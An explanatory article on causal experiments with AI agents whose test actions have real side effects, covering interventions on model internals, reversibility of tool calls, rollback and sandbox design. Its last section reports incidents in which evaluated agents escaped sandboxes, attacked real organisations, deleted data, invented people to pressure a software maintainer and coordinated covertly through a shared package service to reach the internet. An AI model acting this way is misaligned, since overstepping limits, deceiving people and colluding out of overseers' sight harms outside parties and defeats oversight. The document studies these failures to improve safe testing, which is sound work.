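# Running causal experiments on AI agents whose test actions have real side effects

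## What a causal experiment on an acting agent is

In a causal experiment on an AI agent, researchers change one thing about the agent or its situation and compare its behaviour with and without the change, in order to explain that behaviour. For example, a company whose agent has wiped a folder wants to know whether the wording of the request, a misread file or something inside the model led to the deletion, because each cause calls for a different repair. These experiments are difficult because the actions being studied change things outside the laboratory.

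An agent here is an AI system that chooses an action, sees the result and acts again. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The model receives a request and produces an action, such as a database query or a piece of code, then takes the action's output as input for the next step. Such agents can run code, alter databases and in some cases access funds. A rollout is one complete run, including the agent's actions and the responses to them. A side effect is any change that a test run makes outside the experiment's own records. For example, an agent may send an email during a test, which a researcher cannot recall the way they could discard a chatbot's text.

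An imaginary office agent has access to a company's file server. When an employee tells it to free disk space, it deletes a batch of old project folders. Researchers suspect that the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) contain a signal meaning "a backup exists", and that this signal causes the agent to delete. How could they test this?

### Seeing and doing

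They could start by collecting a thousand past rollouts and training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, to detect the backup signal. Suppose they find that the agent deleted files in nine out of ten rollouts where the signal was present and in one out of ten where it was absent. This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the signal causes the deletions. Employees who mention last night's backup may also be the ones who write "clear everything out". The wording would then be a confounder, a common cause of both the signal and the deletions, and the signal itself might have no effect.

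The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical language around this difference between seeing and doing. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that one observes x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that one intervenes to set x. A shop's records of what customers bought at each past price do not show what would happen if the shop doubled the price tomorrow, because customers react to the change and earlier rises happened under different conditions. Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot settle such questions, "regardless of how big the data".

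*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, so in the expert's records P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. If a program opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is, its chance of finding the prize is P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. The expert's records are accurate, but they give the wrong probability for the same action by the program, because the prize's location determines which box the expert opens and has no effect on which box the program opens. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines an intervention as setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

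Causal assumptions can sometimes replace an experiment. If the wording of the request were the only thing that influenced both the signal and the deletions, the researchers could compare rollouts with the same wording and average the results over the wordings. But the logs cannot establish that nothing else influenced both. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional questions.

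*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's distinction to the insides of language models. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that those activations affect refusal, the researcher has to change them, and the conclusion then covers only the conditions tested.

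This worry is practical as well as logical. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of three language models navigating a small grid, to read which available move was best. At 34% to 58% of the positions examined, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. So a model's activations can contain readable information that should determine its choice but doesn't, and the same could be true of the backup signal.

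### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the agent or its situation, made to see what that part causes. Researchers who study agents use five main kinds:

- Editing an input changes something the agent reads, such as the line in a directory listing that shows a backup folder.
- Changing an instruction rewrites the request or the standing rules, for example by adding "ask before deleting".
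- Ablation removes or blanks out an internal component of the model.
- Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way.
- Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, to find which ones carry an effect.

The activations at one layer can be written as a list of numbers h, and the suspected signal as a direction d of length one in the same space. Steering replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength of the push. Ablation subtracts the part of h along d, giving h − (h·d)d. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used this form of ablation. After either edit, the rest of the model runs as usual.

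Ablating the backup signal would test whether the agent's deletions depend on it. If the agent chooses to delete in 80% of trials with the signal intact and in 30% without it, the signal contributes to deletion in those situations. If the rate doesn't change, either the signal only correlates with deletion or the model also holds the same information elsewhere.

Different interventions can lead to very different conclusions about the same agent. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several on one model moving through a text maze. When they appended a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual choice, and switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred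 move in 9.6% of cases. Steering produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Patching in the activations for a whole stretch of up to twelve tokens (word fragments) did so in 20.8% of cases in the best layer. Okcu and colleagues add that the weak results do not show that the model ignores the information, only that these edits do not control it.

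*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied a closer analogue to the backup signal, an internal signal that encoded a belief about an opponent's strategy. In around 70% of trials, steering that signal moved the model's choices towards the ones it made when the belief was true. That figure is far above 3.6%, so a null result from a single method should not persuade anyone that the backup signal has no effect.

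Researchers can also misinterpret a successful intervention. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for two directions in models that could call a calculator or a search engine: one that predicted whether the model needed the tool and one that predicted whether it would call it. Near the model's output, the two were almost at right angles. Steering along the calling direction reversed 66% to 100% of the model's mistaken decisions, which shows that this direction influences the call but doesn't establish what role the "need" signal plays. Similarly, researchers could find a direction that switches deletion on and off and conclude that it represents "a backup exists" when it only represents "delete".

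### Why not run the test on the live server?

Comparing deletion rates requires many rollouts, and the unaltered agent deletes files in most of them. Someone has to restore the files from backups each time, and any files without a backup are lost permanently. More generally, some actions can be undone more fully than others.

The problem is worse in the most informative trials, which are those where the signal and the facts disagree. To check that the signal itself drives the choice, the researchers would want to switch it on by steering when there is no backup. If their hypothesis is right, the agent then destroys the only copy of the data, so getting a positive result means losing the data.

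The ablated agent is no safer to run without restrictions. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026) warns that editing the internals of tool-using models can alter behaviour outside the intended target. An agent that no longer deletes folders might instead move them or change their permissions.

Runs in a live test can also interfere with each other, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several runs share one real workspace and one deletes a file, the others no longer start from the same conditions. The usual remedy is a sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching real systems or people, but sandboxes sometimes fail.

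### The agent's choice and the world's response

How much can researchers learn without executing anything? The probability of a rollout splits in a way that answers this. Let o₀ be what the agent sees at the start, aₜ its action at step t, and oₜ₊₁ the response it receives. Let hₜ be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has seen and done up to that choice. Then

p(rollout) = p(o₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) × W(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) ]

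where the symbol ∏ means "multiply together over all steps". The agent factor, π, is the probability that the agent chooses this action given the history. The world factor, W, is the probability that the world responds in this way to that action. In the disk example, π covers the choice between "delete the folder" and "list the largest files", and W covers whether the server replies "done" or "permission denied".

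The formula is standard in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states it for settings where the agent can see the full state of the world. Both factors here depend on the history instead, because a company's workspace may hold millions of files and an office agent cannot see all of it.

Anyone with access to the model can calculate the agent factor offline, without executing any commands. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can use these to calculate the probability of an action. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, divided the probability of the token that opens a tool call by the sum of that probability and the probability of the most likely alternative. When an action can be worded in many ways, researchers can instead sample a few hundred replies to the same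 history and count the deletions, first with the signal intact and then with it ablated.

The world factor has no such shortcut. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as completely determined by the environment and unaffected by the agent's policy. Even someone who knew everything about the model's internals could not tell from them whether the server keeps deleted files for thirty days. Researchers must either let the real world respond or use a model of it. Li and colleagues built a simulator that looks up facts in the real workspace through read-only queries and then predicts what an action would return. On three agent benchmarks, candidate runs chosen with this simulator's help had a success rate averaging 40 percentage points higher than runs chosen with the help of a simulator that worked from a single prompt.

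### Next-action claims and outcome claims

Suppose the researchers ablate the backup signal. This replaces the agent factor π with a new one, π′, and leaves W unchanged. Two kinds of claim about the effect are then no longer equivalent.

A next-action claim is about which action the agent would choose in a given situation under the intervention. For the disk agent, it is a claim about the difference π′(delete | h) − π(delete | h) at some history h. This difference does not involve W, so researchers can check the claim offline.

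An outcome claim, such as "ablating the signal would reduce data loss", is about what would happen over a whole rollout. To evaluate this claim, researchers must add up the probabilities of all the rollouts that end in data loss, and each probability contains a world factor for every step.

In a hypothetical example, ablation lowers the chance of deletion at a certain history from 80% to 30%. If a deletion there has a 1% chance of destroying the only copy, the risk of loss from that step falls by half a percentage point. If the chance is 50%, the risk falls by 25 points, although the effect on the next action is the same. The rollout also continues after that step. The server may refuse the deletion and the agent may then look for administrator rights, or the ablated agent may compress the folders instead and fill the disk. Each response creates a history that the researchers may never have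 examined, and a claim about the next action doesn't cover unexamined histories.

Lorè and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in one study. They had pairs of small language models play ten-round games, with or without a short message before each move, and counted how often a player switched its action from one round to the next. Over complete games, messages reduced switching by 73.5 percentage points in one model, Granite. The researchers then held recorded histories fixed and deleted only the partner's latest message. Granite's expected switching rate hardly changed. The two results measure different interventions, because the first comparison removes every message and the second removes only one. Still, someone who saw only the fixed-history result could easily have concluded that messages do little to reduce Granite's switching.

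Lorè and colleagues also ablated an internal direction in another model, Qwen, and let the games play out. Switching rose from 6% to 70% at the most sensitive layer. The ablated model remained confident at each move but alternated between moves from round to round, a pattern that a single choice could not reveal. They ran no matching ablation of random directions, so the result shows that play is sensitive to this edit, but not that ablating a random direction would have less effect. They could let every game run to its end because the agent's world consisted of a payoff table and another language model.

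For most agents of practical interest, researchers can compute the next action from recorded inputs, but often can't compute its effects from the same records. For a language model with tools, they can compute the next command from a recorded session, but its effect depends on permissions, other users and backups that the session may not show. For a robot, they can compute the arm's next movement from recorded camera images, but whether the glass breaks depends on its weight and how it sits in the grip. For a trading program, they can compute the next order from recorded prices, but a large order moves the price, and the records don't show how other traders would respond to that change.

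## When an action can be undone

In planning theory, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this definition to design a filter that blocks an agent's tool calls when it finds no acceptable way back. The definition doesn't specify what belongs to "the state" or who must be able to restore it. For the office agent that deletes project folders, whether a test run has left the company unharmed depends on the answers to these questions.

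### The agent's memory and the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates two kinds of state. An agent's epistemic state is its context, which holds everything it has read, written and concluded so far. The world state is the changes its actions have made outside that context. Epistemic state is data, so whoever runs the agent can always cut it back to an earlier point. If the researchers remove the last ten messages from the office agent's context, it carries on as if it had never deleted the folders, but they are still gone.

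Researchers can repeat a next-action test as often as they like, but when they test an outcome claim live, they must undo the effects of each trial.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that if an agent takes an action with no exact inverse, and the user then wants something incompatible with it, no planning method can spare the agent from having to make amends. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, a better model doesn't help here, but a better tool can, such as a delete command that moves files to a recycle bin.

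### Five classes and three conditions

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take. The examples below use the draft labels from their registry. Git records the history of a project's files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
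| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Clearing the changes queued for the next Git commit | Ask every time |
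| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, the R1 standard, requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the actor already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a log may show exactly what a file contained while the agent lacks permission to write to that folder.

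An action's class depends on the setting. Deleting a private folder may be R1 on a server that has just saved a copy and R4 on one that hasn't. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower an action to R1 by confirming beforehand that a copy has been saved, and the action returns to its original class if the save fails. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, however.

Their registry labels 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools only read, but 57% of the 203 that can change something are labeled irreversible. These figures count tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

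The registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 of them a class. Only 75 of these ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, and 67 were higher than the registry's. Agreement was good at the extremes, where 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools matched, but only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 did. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe a change and who can perform the recovery.

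The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so 50.7% understates agreement across the registry. Weighting the classes by their real sizes gives about 74%. But Waghmare and Sufi say that one co-author approving an AI's suggestions is not independent evidence of accuracy. The review still suggests that people should distrust the label "exactly restorable" until someone has tested the recovery.

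### An email, an order, a payment and a glass

If a mail server holds outgoing email for thirty seconds, an agent that cancels a message within that time leaves no trace, because the message was never sent. Once someone has read the message, deleting it from their mailbox doesn't make them forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery to outsiders as R4. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Either classification can be right, depending on the content, because a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary list.

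An agent might place a limit order (an offer to trade only at a stated price or better) to buy 1,000 shares at €20. If nobody sells and the agent cancels the order, its account is exactly as before. But other traders may have seen the order and changed their own, so the condition about outsiders fails. If someone does sell, the agent can no longer cancel. It can resell the shares, perhaps at €19.90, and lose €100 plus fees. It could not have known the resale price in advance, so the action doesn't clearly meet the R2 requirement of a bounded, knowable cost either.

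Whether a mistaken payment can be undone depends largely on who controls the refund. If the supplier has to agree to return the money, recovery needs an outside party and the payment belongs in R3. If a contract guarantees a refund for a fixed fee, R2 is plausible. Even then, the account may have been overdrawn for three days and a wage payment may have failed. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

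A robot that drops a plastic cup can pick it up. If it drops a glass and the glass shatters, the robot can't restore it, though a new one may satisfy the owner. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to physical state in R3, which is cautious for the cup and too lenient for an heirloom. Their definition of compensation also depends on the actor accepting the remaining difference, but when the glass belongs to someone else, the owner's acceptance should count.

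### Restoring the past can destroy later work

On Monday the office agent deletes a budget file. On Tuesday a colleague rebuilds it from an old copy and adds the new quarter's figures. On Wednesday an administrator overwrites the rebuilt file with Monday's backup. This restores the original byte for byte but erases the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss with small test files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved original erased the later work in all four files. A guard that restored the original only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits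 were on the same line, the merge also changed nothing.

In Git, the documented undo command restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit. If a contributor had added another commit since then, the command removed that commit from the tip of the project's history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file survived on disk. If the agent's commit completed a pending merge of two branches, the undo lost the markers recording that merge.

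In SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action restored the database to its original state but also deleted the row. Comparing only the original and final states would have shown a perfect recovery.

These tests used artificial cases chosen to probe particular claims, with two text versions of each Git and SQLite scenario. Later changes always arrived one at a time, so the tests did not cover recovery while two people are writing at once. The results show that these failures happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

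An undo should aim for the state the world would now be in if the agent had not acted, which is a causal notion. Restoring Monday's backup on Wednesday misses that target because the backup lacks the new quarter's figures. A merge comes close when the later work doesn't depend on the agent's change.

An action is harder to undo when later work depends on it. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a command shell that changes the real files but keeps the old versions, so that a user can undo one operation much later without undoing everything after it. Version numbers show whether the same file has since been changed. But if one operation installs a software package and another installs a second package that needs it, undoing only the first installation breaks the second, even though no file may show a conflict. The researchers expect that detecting such cases would require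 extensive tracing of what each program reads.

### Compensation instead of restoration

Database researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. A long transaction that locks its data until it finishes makes other users who need that data wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into shorter transactions so that other users can work between them. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed ones did.

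*Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* gives the example of a trip booking. The system books a car and a flight but can't find a hotel room, so it cancels both. Each cancellation undoes the booking in practical terms but doesn't necessarily return the database to its original state. Before the flight was canceled, another customer may have found it full and gone elsewhere.

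Such leftovers matter in an experiment even when they harm nobody. In one SQLite test, dropping a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table. Compensation such as a refund may satisfy the company, but it leaves two entries in the account's history. An agent that reads this history in the next trial no longer starts from the same conditions, which may spoil the measurement.

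Compensation also requires knowing what happened. *UndoBench* (2026) points out that a remote service can carry out a request even if the network loses its reply. An agent that tries to make a payment and sees only an error cannot tell whether there is a payment to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

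### Reversible does not mean harmless

An agent that switches off a hospital's alarm system can restore the setting exactly by switching it back on ten minutes later, but a patient may have died in the meantime. Posting a harmless greeting on a public page is irreversible but hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep reversibility separate from severity and from whether the agent had permission. An experimenter needs to assess both how bad the effect could be while it lasts and what would remain after recovery.

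Even reading can lead to harm, because an agent that has read a private file can leak its contents in the web address it requests next. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs, 29 of which contained a successful attack that they could tie to a specific action. A rule requiring approval only for writes would have paused the agent before 18 of those actions. Their own rule would have paused it before all 29. The additional 11 are entirely due to treating web requests as possible disclosures once the agent has read data.

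### Measuring lost options

A yes-or-no definition of reversibility also fails to distinguish losing one file from losing a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a graded measure for training agents to avoid unnecessary damage. It measures how many states of the world the agent could still bring about, compared with a baseline.

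Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version this is the highest probability, over everything the agent could do, of ever getting from x to y. Another version gives less credit to states that take longer to reach. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline and S the set of all states, relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × ∑ₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

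where the sum runs over every state x in S. Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach don't offset it.

On a server with three folders and no backups, each folder is either present or deleted, so there are eight possible states. An agent that starts with all three folders can reach all eight. Deleting one folder leaves four states reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting all three leaves one state reachable, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. If the agent can restore every folder from backups, the relative reachability penalty is zero.

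The example also shows that counting all states equally reflects little of what people value. With more folders, the penalty for deleting k of them is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the first deletion adds 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, possibly learned from human feedback.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one simulated grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent whose relative-reachability penalty used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because once the customer eats the sushi, no state that contains it can be reached. Restoring Monday's backup is the same mistake, since it also treats other people's legitimate changes as damage.

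Comparing the world with one where the agent did nothing from the start solves the sushi problem but creates another. One agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. It collected the reward, then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, and project both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this method avoided both problems.

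The evidence comes only from small grid worlds. The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical for a company's server. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car would not be penalized. The measure also covers only what the agent could bring about, so it doesn't reflect that a stranger has read the file.

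### What current systems can undo

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at Amazon that saves a file's old contents before each edit by its file tools. Rewinding the agent to an earlier turn restores those files along with its conversation. A computer-checked proof shows that an edit can be reversed, assuming Git's storage returns what it saved. The saved copies last only until Git clears out old data.

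L3M also has a category for effects that may already have reached the outside world, although the system can still restore the agent's own state. It cannot take back a web request or code that the agent has sent to another server. By default, it still allows both without review if a human has approved the destinations in advance, so permission to act without review does not show that an action can be undone.

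Before an agent acts, the filter by Kang and colleagues looks for a recovery path. It searches a handwritten table of which tools reverse which others, scores the path by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is too low. Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models in three customer-service settings, and it raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations. Those scores don't measure how much harm the filter prevented, and finding a path in the table doesn't guarantee that recovery will work.

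Few researchers have built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found some form of rollback in 27. That count includes systems that only revert the agent's own memory, so the ability to undo external effects such as payments is rarer still. The exact number is uncertain because, in a second round of coding on part of the collection, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. But coding errors could not explain the gap between the 27 works with rollback and the 269 that covered retrieving stored information. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

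Newer research has begun to measure whether agents can restore an earlier state. In one setting of *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that operate a computer did so less than 1% of the time on average, and they rarely tried.

Rollback can also cause new side effects. When an operator restores an agent to a point before a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Because its new request may be worded slightly differently, the bank may not recognise it as a duplicate. Ding and colleagues describe a system that prevents this by keeping a record of irreversible effects outside the agent's memory. When the restored agent tries to pay, the system returns the recorded result without sending the request.

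## Sandboxes and how they have failed

When an action cannot be undone, researchers can try to confine its effects to the experiment. A sandbox does this by giving the agent an environment that they can discard after each run. The office agent, for instance, could work on a copy of the file server filled with invented project folders. Even if it deleted all of them, the next run would start from a fresh copy.

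In July 2026, three organisations found that agents in their tests had attacked real computer systems or tried to deceive real people. All three were measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and believed that the agents were adequately contained. The agents behaved badly, but the design of each experiment also gave them the opportunity.

### What a sandbox has to isolate

Calling an agent "isolated" means little without listing what it is isolated from. Files and running programs are the simplest to isolate, because an agent with its own disk and processor time can't touch the company's documents. The network is harder, since a single open connection can give the agent access to everything else. A real password or access key left in a fake office gives the agent real power, because it carries the authority of whoever issued it. Money needs a separate barrier, such as a payment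 account with no funds. People need one too, because an agent can harm someone with an email without access to that person's computer.

A sandbox can block some kinds of access and leave others open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its agents in virtual machines that kept them away from its other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent tried to break out. But the agents had open internet access and could contact anyone online, so the sandbox protected AISI's other systems but not the public.

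Information can also leak into a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which an open-source agent, OpenClaw, worked out the name of the institute running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken countermeasures. An agent that can tell who is testing it may behave differently than it would elsewhere, although such a leak harms no outsider directly.

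### Virtual machines, mock services and imitated tools

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. Researchers install the programs the agent would normally use, save a snapshot (a copy of the machine's disk and memory) and return to it before each run. Every run therefore starts from the same conditions, which isn't possible on a shared live server. The file system and database respond as they would in the office because they are the same software. But restoring a snapshot doesn't undo effects outside the machine, such as an email the agent has already sent.

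A mock service is a small program that stands in for an outside service. A mock bank can accept a transfer, reduce a made-up balance and return "payment complete" without any connection to a real bank. Mocks fail when the agent makes a request that the programmer didn't foresee. If the agent tries to reverse the payment and nobody wrote that function, the mock returns an error that the real bank would not have returned, and everything the agent does next is a response to that error. Researchers often combine the two methods, using real software for files and mocks for email and payments.

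Building mocks for dozens of tools takes a lot of work. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a system that avoids this work. When an agent calls a tool, a second language model reads the tool's description and the calls so far, then writes a reply the tool might have given, so no real tool runs. Another model reads the finished rollout and judges whether the agent did something risky. The researchers wrote 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools, and even the safest agent failed 23.9% of them by the automatic judge's assessment.

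Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would have been failures in the real world. Almost a third would not, so the method is better at finding situations worth a closer look than at estimating how often an agent would do harm. The percentage covers only the failures that ToolEmu reported, so it doesn't show how many ToolEmu missed.

Later systems extend the idea from single tools to whole scenarios. Anthropic has used a system called Petri to assess each of its new Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An "auditor" model simulates the situation that the tested model faces, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Li and colleagues' simulator consults the real workspace, so it relies less on guesswork.

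Imitated tools are most useful when real ones would be too dangerous. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave it tools that another language model imitated. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. No commands actually ran, so there was nothing to clean up. But every reply was a language model's guess about how the world would respond.

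### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI's test compared an existing practice network with a new one. Seven models attempted the challenge across 122 runs, with internet access that AISI had deliberately enabled. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that made 43 attempts in all, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made 35. The five other models made 44 attempts between them and took no such actions. These counts give rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run therefore made it easier in later runs, and a statistical test that treated each run as separate would overstate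 the certainty of its result.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It also acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of people outside the experiment.

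The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it writes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Anthropic: told they were offline

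Each model in Anthropic's tests was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet throughout, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, and neither company had checked.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text.

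The worst harm came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one, and the model took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the real company's data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model also deleted records. If the company had no other copy of them, the loss was irreversible.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

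Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. By the end of July, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The tests might have continued without OpenAI's disclosure.

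Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. After further work, including replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

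The flawed design made that mistake easy because the prompt said the targets were simulated when they were real. When a model attacked one, the record of the run fitted two explanations equally well. The model may have believed the prompt, or it might have attacked even if it had known the target was real. These explanations call for different fixes. An accurate description of the test's connections would have avoided the confusion, and isolating the test from real systems would have prevented the harm as well.

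### OpenAI: a shared service inside the walls

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access. Each worked in its own container, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine. Containers keep programs apart, but they usually share the core of one operating system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that because many of the agents needed to install software, the company let them use Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages and had its own internet connection.

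Agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access began leaving each other messages in this service, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers (server processes) behind the platform's dataset service. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

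There had been several chances to stop this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, so they took it offline and closed the flaws they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Four days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

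OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

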